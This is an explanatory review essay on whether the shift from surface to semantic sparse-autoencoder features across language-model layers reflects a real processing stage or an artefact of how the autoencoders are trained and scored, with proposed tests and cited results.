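# Is the surface-to-semantic shift in language models a computational stage or an artefact of sparse autoencoders?

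## Layers, features and sparse autoencoders

A large language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word or word piece in the input. Researchers train small neural networks called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these numbers to break them into components, called features, that a person can interpret. SAEs for early layers tend to yield features that respond to particular words, spellings or punctuation marks. SAEs for later layers of the same model yield more features that respond to meanings. The cause of this shift is an open question.

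Two features show the contrast. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer model from 2019, that fires on "Manhattan" and its variants "manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". Neighbouring features do the same for "triangle" or "Egyptian". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge halfway up a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It fires on English references to the bridge, and also strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The researchers had removed any English in brackets from these sentences, so shared spelling cannot explain the response. On every one of them, the feature had the highest average activation in a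 dictionary of about 34 million features.

These are hand-picked cases from two models, but broader surveys suggest the same trend. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes English features from layers 0 and 2 as mostly punctuation, function words and short common phrases, those from layers 4 and 8 as longer phrases and clauses, and those from layer 15 as patterns of discourse and style. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured the trend using token entropy. For each feature, they took the texts that activate it most and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The entropy of that distribution, $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, is zero for a feature that fires on only one token and grows as the activation spreads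 over more tokens. In trained Pythia models, it rises with depth. But token entropy measures only this spread, so a feature that fires on a hundred unrelated words scores as high as one that fires on a hundred wordings of a single idea.

A surface feature responds to form alone, such as a token, a spelling or a fixed phrase, while a semantic feature responds to a meaning across different wordings. The shift from surface to semantic features may be a distinct stage, in which a bounded group of layers turns surface information into meaning, or a gradual change with no boundary. SAEs may also produce some or all of the shift, because the features they learn depend on how they were trained as well as on the underlying model. Whether the shift exists, how sharp it is and which layers it occurs in are separate questions, and evidence on one need not settle the others.

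### From token to prediction

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of learned numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

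$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector along the way. The attention block, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between positions. For each position it computes a weight for every position up to that point, and it adds in a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. The feed-forward block, $\mathrm{MLP}$, works on each position alone: it expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

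Because the blocks add to the stream and never overwrite it, the vector at any layer is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

The residual stream at the final layer is a sum that still includes the original embedding $h_0$. If a block's output has no component along some direction, the stream's component along that direction stays the same. A later block can erase that component only by adding its negative.

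This matters for the surface-to-semantic shift because a feature that an SAE finds at layer 10 may have entered the residual stream at layer 2, or with the embedding. Its presence at layer 10 shows that the information is there, but not which layer computed it. Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that an SAE has to capture every aspect of the activation, whatever the neighbouring block is computing. The mix of features at a given depth therefore reflects both new computation and information carried forward from earlier layers.

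### Superposition

Many of a layer's individual coordinates are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its layers have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it has far more that are nearly perpendicular. When the directions of two features overlap, a readout along one also picks up part of the other if it is active on the same input. This interference is rare if each feature is rarely active.

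*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose a single number stores the first feature as positive values and the second as negative values. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers the first feature exactly, except when both are active at once, and the same decoder with the sign reversed recovers the second. As the features become rarer, the share of variance that this decoder leaves unexplained goes to zero, whereas every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

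If each activation is the sum of a few directions from a very large set, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a dictionary-learning algorithm that searches for sparse sums may recover that set. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used this argument in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* to justify some of the first SAEs for language models. But superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise for other reasons, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that the model stores its information in those units.

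### The autoencoder

An SAE takes the vector $h$ at one layer and one token position, computes a list $z$ of feature activations, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction that one feature reads from the stream, and the matching column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature writes back. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a feature should be treated as the pair of directions, because the tokens that switch it on can differ from the tokens that it makes the model more likely to output.

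Training adjusts the matrices to make $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping $z$ sparse. Templeton and colleagues minimised the average, over a large body of text, of

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2 ,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder column of feature $i$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for activity, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy it is. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ closes a loophole: without it, training could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen every column to match, which would lower the charge with no gain in sparsity. No term in this objective refers to meaning. In the resulting dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. A large part of the biggest dictionary was idle, as about 65% of its 34 million features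 never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

Two settings shape any dictionary. Width is the number of features, and sparsity is how many of them may be active at once. The configurations that Cho and colleagues analysed show how much published families of SAEs differ:

| SAE family | Language model | Stream dimension | Features per layer | Function $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| res-jb | GPT-2 Small | 768 | 24,576 | ReLU |
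| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 16,384 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |

The sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small have 32 features for each dimension of the residual stream, while those for Gemma-2-9B have fewer than five. The autoencoders were also trained differently, so differences in the shift between these models may partly reflect the autoencoders' width and training.

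The functions in the last column enforce sparsity in different ways. ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty on activity to keep the number of active features small, but the penalty also shrinks the values of features that are clearly present. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores at each position and discards the others, so $k$ sets the sparsity directly. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ features per token across a batch, so some tokens get more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

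Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. Crosscoders use one shared dictionary for several layers, but Barez and colleagues report that they need much more computing power. With separate SAEs, the features of layers 5 and 6 come from two independent training runs, so feature 400 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 400 in the other. Anyone who wants to follow a feature upward through the layers has to match the dictionaries afterwards.

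### How features get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder produces directions but does not label them. To name a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature activates most strongly, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues then test the description by having a language model use it to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation. Among the first five features of one layer-1 dictionary, the one described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, below the zero expected from random predictions.

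Tests that need less compute have largely replaced this one. In detection, a language model has to pick out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and has to determine whether the marked tokens activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues instead used Claude 3 Opus to grade how well a description fits the text at the point of activation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

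These checks mainly test whether the concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. Their translated Wikipedia sentences served only as a basic check. Labelling a feature also describes the contexts in which it fires without testing its role in the model. Shi and colleagues note that the network may not use a feature even if words describe it well.

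Labels can omit detail even for simple features. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other features in the same dictionary fire on the apostrophe in "we'll" and the one in "don't". "Apostrophe" would be a fair label for each feature, but it wouldn't show which apostrophes the feature fires on.

### Three senses of "semantic"

Studies of the shift count semantic features layer by layer, but they do not all count the same thing.

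In one sense, a feature is semantic if it stays active when the same content is reworded. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this as sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it. In TopK dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, features that fire on at least half of all inputs had a sensitivity of 0.998 in a narrow dictionary and 0.956 in a wider one with a larger $k$. For rare features, which fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, the figures were 0.650 and 0.585. The high figures for common features are weak evidence that those features track meaning, since a feature that is active most of the time will stay active after almost any change of text. The figures for rare features depend on the dictionary. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to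 0.497, although the reconstruction improved and the language model was unchanged. This is partly because a paraphrase can push a feature just below the cutoff, so that other features take its place among the top $k$.

Liu and Deng use "semantic" in a different sense, to mean a coherent cluster of tokens. They use no texts. Instead, they multiply a feature's writing direction by the unembedding matrix, which shows the tokens that the feature promotes. They call the feature semantic if the top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings and the effect concentrates on few of them. They run a parallel test on the reading direction with the embedding matrix. Their example of a cluster that passes the spelling criterion is "http", "HTTP" and "https", but a feature for that cluster is a surface feature by the definition above. Other clusters in their sample cross languages, such as one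 that joins "perfect" and "flawless" to the Spanish "perfección", so their category includes both surface and semantic features.

In the remaining sense, a feature is semantic if a judge, usually a language model, decides that it represents a concept. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this criterion in a blinded test. A feature passes if at least six of ten strongly activating passages, all from different documents, share a stable concept or function and no surface rule is enough to explain them. For example, a feature fails if it fires on "wait" both where a model is revising its plan and where someone is asked to wait by a door. At layer 21 of the model Qwen3.5-9B, 17.2% of the features in an ordinary token-by-token dictionary passed. A dictionary that encoded the average activation over a span of 32 to 512 tokens reached 34.8%, although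 it used the same training text and the same layer activations.

In looser versions of the judged sense, the judge only assigns each feature to a category. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses GPT-4 to sort features into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other. Two trained annotators then checked 500 features per layer and reclassified 11% of those GPT-4 had labelled semantic.

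The "Manhattan" feature fits the token-cluster sense almost perfectly. It should fail Wang and colleagues' test, because a rule about spelling explains it completely. But it could still score well on invariance to wording, since most paraphrases of a sentence about Manhattan keep the name. A dictionary full of such features would therefore look highly semantic or almost entirely superficial, depending on the measure.

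## Four readings of the shift and what each predicts

A rise in semantic features with depth has four possible explanations, whichever sense of "semantic" a study adopts. The model may change within a bounded group of layers (the stage reading) or gradually over many layers (the gradual reading). The dictionary method may instead produce the shift, with no such change in the model (the strong artefact reading). Or the model may change with depth, while the method determines how sharp the change looks and where it appears (the weak artefact reading). The weak artefact reading is therefore compatible with either a stage or a gradual change inside the model.

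### A stage or a gradual change

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) give the clearest statement of the stage reading in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. Without using SAEs, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of every layer's activations in five 32-layer models. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe the cloud of activations locally. They conclude that a model undergoes a phase transition in a central group of layers, rather than refining its representations gradually. In these layers, the dimension peaks and the processing of abstract linguistic information begins.

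*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. During detokenization, the model joins neighbouring tokens into words and names. During feature engineering, it builds features that move from shallow syntax towards richer semantics. Prediction ensembling then turns these features into candidates for the next token, and residual sharpening removes features that add noise to the final choice. The surface-to-semantic shift would fall in the first two stages. This claim is weaker than Cheng and colleagues', because Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy, allow stages to overlap and describe feature engineering as iterative.

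*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also divides the layers into three phases, with estimated breakpoints. In the earliest phase, layers add nearly perpendicular directions to the residual stream, and in the last, their updates concentrate on a single candidate token. These phases describe how a prediction forms, and a model could pass through all of them without any boundary between surface and semantic features.

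Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, mainly during training or with growing model size. They do not assume that the shift is sudden, so the term does not by itself imply a boundary either.

The gradual reading starts from the way layers add to the residual stream. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, which Lad and colleagues summarise, each layer moves the stream a little in a direction that lowers the prediction error. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes the general picture in similar terms: early layers tend to encode local and surface-level information, and later ones "progressively integrate" more abstract representations. (The stages in its title are stages of training, not of depth.)

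The gradual reading is also compatible with abrupt changes. Suppose a model joins the pieces of a split word at layer 3, identifies a person at layer 9 and settles the sense of an ambiguous verb at layer 14. Each change could be abrupt, but the average over many such cases would rise smoothly, and meaning would not arise in any one group of layers. Smooth curves are hard to interpret because they would also appear if every token went through one sharp transition whose depth varied from token to token. The shift would then be a step in processing that had no fixed place in the network.

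### What counts as a computational stage

The stage reading is testable only if "computational stage" is defined. A range of layers is a computational stage if the content of the residual stream changes across it, most of that change happens within it, its own attention and feed-forward blocks produce the change, and later processing depends on the result.

The requirement about the range can be put in numbers. Let $s_\ell$ be some measure of semantic content at layer $\ell$, in a model with layers 1 to $L$. The share of the total rise that falls between layers $a$ and $b$ is

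$$\frac{s_b - s_a}{s_L - s_1}.$$

A perfectly even rise gives a share of $(b-a)/(L-1)$, and counting as a stage requires a share well above that. The exact cutoff is a convention, so sharpness is a matter of degree.

A change in content alone does not meet the definition. Suppose the early layers write all the semantic information into the stream, and layers 10 to 14 only cancel token information. A dictionary for layer 9 would contain many token features, while one for layer 15 would contain mostly semantic features. The features would shift from surface to semantic even though layers 10 to 14 computed no semantic information.

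Researchers still sometimes infer a computational stage from the information a layer contains. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) identifies layer 22 of a 40-layer model as a "semantic processing layer", based on earlier studies that found semantic information in the middle and later layers. Those studies used probes, small classifiers that predict a given property from a layer's activations. But information detected at layer 22 with a probe or an SAE may have entered the residual stream much earlier.

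Activations can also contain information that the model does not use. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model, which the model's computations use. In one example, a model takes in two numbers and treats them as independent, although every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve, but no computation in the model depends on it. The same could be true of a semantic feature. Legal texts and recipes use different words, so activations may carry a text's topic even if no later layer uses it.

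Evidence for a stage must therefore include the outputs of individual blocks, which show where new content enters the residual stream, and interventions, which show whether later layers rely on that content.

### How the method could produce or distort the shift

The strong artefact reading is logically possible, but no named researcher defends it. The best case for it starts with attention, which mixes vectors from other positions into the residual stream even if the weights have learned nothing. The vectors for one token could then form a tight cluster in early layers and spread out in later ones. An SAE can reconstruct a tight cluster with a single feature for that token. Once the clusters overlap, its features have to fire on several tokens, and a language model used to label such a feature may well label it with a theme. Features that look semantic would then become more common with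 depth, even in a network that computes nothing about meaning.

Heap and colleagues come closest to this position. They found that SAEs can get similar interpretability scores on random and trained networks, but they explicitly do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what a trained model adds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model as it was and instead fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. Like Heap and colleagues, they conclude that common evaluation scores are insufficient, which is a much weaker claim than that the shift is an artefact.

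The weak artefact reading has more support. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) ask why SAEs so often return shallow features, such as one for "The" at the start of a sentence. They find it more plausible that the method favours shallow patterns than that language models contain little deep semantic structure. Their reason is that standard training treats every token as an independent example, while meaning usually extends over a passage. Their alternative adds a training term that encourages some features to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that token-level training rewards spelling and formatting details, which compete with meaning for the few features that can be active at once.

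Both arguments concern features within a single layer, but they suggest how a method could distort a trend across layers. If only a fixed number of features can be active, a semantic feature can displace a token feature only by contributing more to the reconstruction. Semantic content could then rise steadily through the model while the dictionaries switch quickly from token features to semantic ones, at the depth where the two kinds contribute about equally. A training recipe that favoured semantic features would move that switch to an earlier layer. The causal role of a token feature can also differ between SAE families, so Cho and colleagues recommend treating the family as an experimental variable.

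### An illustration: a jump made by a cutoff

Even with a perfect dictionary, the way researchers count features can make a gradual change look sharp. In an invented example, every feature in a ten-layer model has a semantic score between 0 and 1. The average score rises by 0.04 per layer, and within each layer the scores are spread evenly over a band 0.10 wide. Researchers label a feature semantic if its score is above 0.5. At layer 4 the band runs from 0.39 to 0.49, so no feature qualifies. At layer 5 it runs from 0.43 to 0.53, so 30% qualify, and by layer 7 all of them do.

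| Layer | Average score | Semantic, cutoff 0.5 | Semantic, cutoff 0.4 | Semantic, cutoff 0.6 | Semantic, cutoff 0.5, band 0.50 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 46% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 70% | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| 7 | 0.56 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 62% |
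| 8 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| 9 | 0.64 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The three steps from layer 4 to layer 7 contain a third of the rise in the average score, as an even rise over nine steps would give, but the entire rise in the share of features labelled semantic. Changing the cutoff also moves the boundary, from around layer 3 at a cutoff of 0.4 to around layer 8 at 0.6. The final column shows that a cutoff produces a jump only if the features within a layer have similar scores. When the scores spread over a band 0.50 wide, the share rises by a steady 8 percentage points per layer. One dictionary could therefore show a jump in the share while another with identical average scores shows a steady rise.

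Published studies use cutoffs too. Cho and colleagues count a feature as single-token if its second-strongest token activates it at least 30% less than the strongest, one word and its variants fill at least 60% of the top 20 places, and the token is a complete word. Raising the two percentages to 40 and 70 cuts the count for GPT-2 Small from 364 to 148. Liu and Deng say that their three measures are continuous and have no apparent cutoff. For the directions that features write, they use each measure's median at the layer two-thirds of the way up as the cutoff for all layers. They found that using other percentiles hardly changed the ranking of the layers. This check supports the trend but doesn't show how sharp it is, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the steps between layers.

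A similar dispute concerns model size. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have recently questioned whether abilities that appear suddenly in larger models reflect real transitions or how they are measured.

Averages avoid the cutoff, but they do not show whether there is a boundary, because semantic content has no natural unit and rescaling a score can make any part of its curve steeper or flatter. A boundary is more convincing if several unrelated measures change at the same layers.

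### Seven tests

Some tests change the network or the dictionary. Researchers can train SAEs on a network with randomised weights, which has learned nothing about language, or apply a different SAE family to the same model. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) train one dictionary on the activations of all layers, so a feature keeps its identity from layer to layer. Because the residual stream preserves information, they expected features to switch on at some layer and stay active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) train several dictionaries on the same activations from different random seeds, which shows how much dictionaries for the same model can differ.

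The remaining tests bypass the SAE's dictionary or change what the model processes. Measuring intrinsic dimension or training probes requires no SAE. Cheng and colleagues also shuffle the tokens of their texts, which preserves word frequencies but destroys syntax and coherence. Lad and colleagues remove single layers, or swap neighbouring ones, and measure how much the model's predictions change.

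| Test | Stage | Gradual | Strong artefact | Weak artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights | No shift | No shift | The same shift as in the trained model | No rise in semantic content, though scores may drift with depth |
| Different SAE family, same model | Jump at the same layers | Smooth rise in each family | Shift may vanish, unless the families share a bias | Shift in each family, but with a different steepness or location |
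| One dictionary for all layers | Many features switch on or off within a few layers | Switching points spread over the whole depth | Shift vanishes if separate training caused it | Shift remains, but its boundary may move |
| Two dictionaries for the same layer | Differences across the boundary far exceed those between seeds | Differences between layers grow steadily with distance | No firm prediction, since a systematic bias would recur with every seed | Distant layers differ more than seeds do, but some apparent jumps do not |
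| Measures without a dictionary | Sharp change at the same layers | Smooth change | No rise in semantic content, though geometry may change | A change, but not necessarily as sharp or at the same layers |
| Shuffled text | Change in the central layers shrinks or vanishes | Rise weakens across many layers | Shift remains | Shift weakens, with a remainder that depends on the recipe |
| Removal of layers | Losing part of the range does far more harm to later semantic content than losing other layers | Harm spreads over many layers | No layers matter for semantic content in particular | Harm need not centre on the layers where dictionaries show a jump |

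A test on a network with randomised weights separates the strong artefact reading from the others. If dictionaries for the random network show no shift, the method does not create one by itself, and the strong reading loses its main support. If they show a full shift, the method can produce the pattern, but the trained model might also change with depth, and only measures that don't use a dictionary could rule that out.

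The most direct test of the weak artefact reading is to apply a different SAE family to the same language model. Comparing Gemma Scope with Llama Scope also changes the model, the tokenizer and the training data, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. If the jump moves from layer 5 to layer 12 when only the SAE training recipe changes, the model alone does not determine its location. Agreement between families is weaker evidence, because they may share a bias towards single tokens.

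The baseline for comparing layers is the share of features that match between two dictionaries trained on the same layer from different seeds. If half match, then a match of one half between layers 5 and 6 is no evidence that the model changes between those layers. This baseline does not apply to every family of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose report that all Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, which could make neighbouring layers look more alike than they would with independently trained dictionaries.

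Shuffled text is less useful for telling a stage from a gradual change, because both depend on coherent input. Shuffling also leaves part of the meaning intact, since "Manhattan" still refers to a place when the words around it are in random order.

Removing a range of layers most directly tests whether the shift is a stage or a gradual change, because it shows whether later processing depends on what those layers produce. Cheng and colleagues call for such experiments to establish a causal link between the high-dimensional phase and language processing. But worse predictions alone would not show that the missing layers supplied meaning, because later layers might fail just from receiving vectors unlike any in training. Researchers therefore also have to measure how much semantic content survives in the later layers, and compare the loss with the effect of removing the same number of layers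 elsewhere.

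## What features read and write at different depths

The most direct evidence about the shift comes from which tokens activate a feature, which tokens it makes more likely, and whether it stays active when the same content is reworded. All of these measurements show features changing with depth, but the results differ for the second half of the network. Some show features continuing to become more semantic there, while others show them becoming more tied to surface form again.

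### Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary

The token-cluster test of Liu and Deng compares a feature's two directions with the model's vocabulary. Let $e_i$ be the direction that feature $i$ reads and $d_i$ the direction it writes. The embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ each have one row per token in the vocabulary, so two products give one score per token:

$$s_i^{\mathrm{in}} = W_E\, e_i, \qquad s_i^{\mathrm{out}} = W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(d_i).$$

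$\mathrm{Norm}$ is the normalisation the model applies just before the unembedding. A high score in the first list means a token's embedding points along the direction the feature reads, so the token should tend to switch the feature on. A high score in the second means the feature makes the token more likely to come next. Both products leave out the layers in between, but a feature at layer 20 reads a stream that twenty layers have already changed, and later layers may transform what it writes.

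The three tests for a semantic feature (similar spellings, similar embeddings and a concentrated effect) apply to either list. Liu and Deng take the ten highest-scoring tokens and compute the similarity in spelling of each pair $a$ and $b$ as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

where $\mathrm{lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other. "http" and "https" score 0.8. For the embeddings they use the average cosine similarity of the same ten tokens. For concentration they convert the top 100 scores into probabilities and require a low entropy.

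The writing-side cutoffs are the medians at layer 27 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The reading-side cutoffs come from an early layer (3 or 6, depending on the model). By construction, half of the features at the reference layer pass each test. The share passing all three at that layer would be 12.5% if the tests were independent and 50% if they always agreed. The percentages therefore mean little by themselves and are informative mainly when compared across layers.

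The cutoffs also vary between models. On the writing side, a feature in Gemma-2-9B must have an average cosine similarity above 0.33 and an entropy below 0.55, whereas the cutoffs in Llama-3.1-8B are 0.09 and 2.91. On the reading side, the entropy test requires almost no concentration, because its cutoffs lie between 4.598 and 4.605 and a hundred equally likely tokens have an entropy of $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$.

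None of the three tests checks whether a feature stays active when a text is reworded. A feature for irony would probably fail all three, however reliably it detected irony, because irony has no characteristic tokens.

### A U, a rise and a fall

The share of features that pass all three tests changes with depth in a different way in each model family:

| Model | Embedding and unembedding | Writing side | Reading side |
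|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Same matrix | U-shape, average 24.0% | U-shape, average 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Same matrix | U-shape, average 25.6% | U-shape, average 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate matrices | Near zero in early layers, over 50% at the last, average 20.8% | Very high in early layers, negligible after the first third, average 8.9% |

The Gemma models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding ($W_E = W_U$). Their SAE features also read and write similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, although it drops to about 0.55 in early layers. If $d_i$ is close to a multiple of $e_i$, then $W_U d_i$ is close to the same multiple of $W_E e_i$, and the two lists rank the tokens in nearly the same order. In that case, neither projection distinguishes features that recognise the current token from features that predict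 the next. The left arm of the U probably consists mostly of the first kind and the right arm of the second. Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so its projections do distinguish the two kinds of feature.

Using the same Llama dictionaries, a study would find that semantic features grow with depth from almost none to more than half if it looked only at what features write, but that they almost disappear if it looked only at what features read. In Gemma, the same method gives a fall followed by a rise.

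Around layer 11 of Llama, fewer than 1% of features pass on either side, so this is where features are furthest from the vocabulary. Although the gap looks like a boundary between two regimes, we can infer little from it about how much meaning the features carry, because a feature that follows a meaning need not resemble any token or cluster of tokens.

Liu and Deng attribute the contrast between the two families to the embeddings, and the algebra supports this, but the contrast could also come from differences in width and training recipe between Llama Scope and Gemma Scope. The choice of cutoff matters more on the reading side than on the writing side. On the writing side, moving the cutoff from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduces the average pass rate in Gemma-2-9B from 50.5% to 10.0%, but the ranking of the layers remains stable. On the reading side in Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation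 with the original curve falls as low as 0.72.

### What the token clusters do in the model

Liu and Deng had another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judge whether a feature's five top tokens express one coherent meaning, without telling it how the feature had scored. The judge's agreement with the three tests, corrected for chance (Cohen's κ), averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect. They sampled only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, which left out borderline cases. They also told the judge to count one word in several capitalisations as a coherent meaning. The result therefore supports using the tests to detect token clusters, which is narrower than detecting meaning.

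Liu and Deng ran an ablation experiment to check whether the clusters affect the model's output. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most strongly, cut the text off at the peak and subtracted the feature's contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the residual stream. For comparison, they removed a feature that had failed all three tests, was active at the same position and had a decoder column of almost the same length. They sampled 100 passing features at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a passing feature changed the logit of its own top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing the comparison feature changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

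Part of that gap comes from the choice of measured token, which is the one that the first feature's direction matches best. The change in the whole next-token distribution is a fairer measure, and it was also larger for the passing features, with a median divergence of 0.02 to 0.38 against at most 0.005 for the comparison. But the passing feature was at its peak activation, while the other only had to be active, so the vectors removed may have differed in size. The experiment is good evidence that these features influence the output, but the exact ratio is less reliable. This kind of ablation also cannot test what the features read.

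Features that fail the token tests can influence the model through attention. Multiplying $d_i$ by a head's query matrix in the next layer shows how the feature changes what its own position attends to. Multiplying it by the key matrix shows how the feature changes how much later positions attend to that position. Liu and Deng simulated the attention between all pairs of features in a dictionary. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten features. On average, 54% of features qualify in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. In at least 93% of pairs at every layer tested, removing the query specialist disturbed the predicted head's attention more than removing a matched control.

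In Gemma, the overall query–key scores are highest in the middle layers, where the fewest features match a token cluster. In Llama, the scores are mostly negative, but their absolute values also peak in the middle layers. Many features in these layers may therefore route information between positions, a role that can't be identified from a list of tokens.

### The same content in another script, language or wording

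Tests that hold the meaning fixed and change the form come closer to the definition of a semantic feature. Serbian suits them well, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the features active on 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts, in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features active on both texts by the number active on at least one:

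$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

When the script changed, the average feature overlap was 0.58, slightly higher than the 0.54 for a paraphrase in the same language and script. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts had an overlap of 0.28. SAE features can evidently stay active when the spelling changes completely. However, the averages cover only three or four layers per model, so they provide little evidence about depth.

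The larger follow-up, Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), covers all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. It uses 300 sentences with professional translations, and native speakers checked the paraphrases. At each layer, Karne recorded which features were active on the last token of each sentence.

| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
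| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | High until a sharp drop near the output |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | Roughly flat |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | High in early layers, then a decline through the second half |
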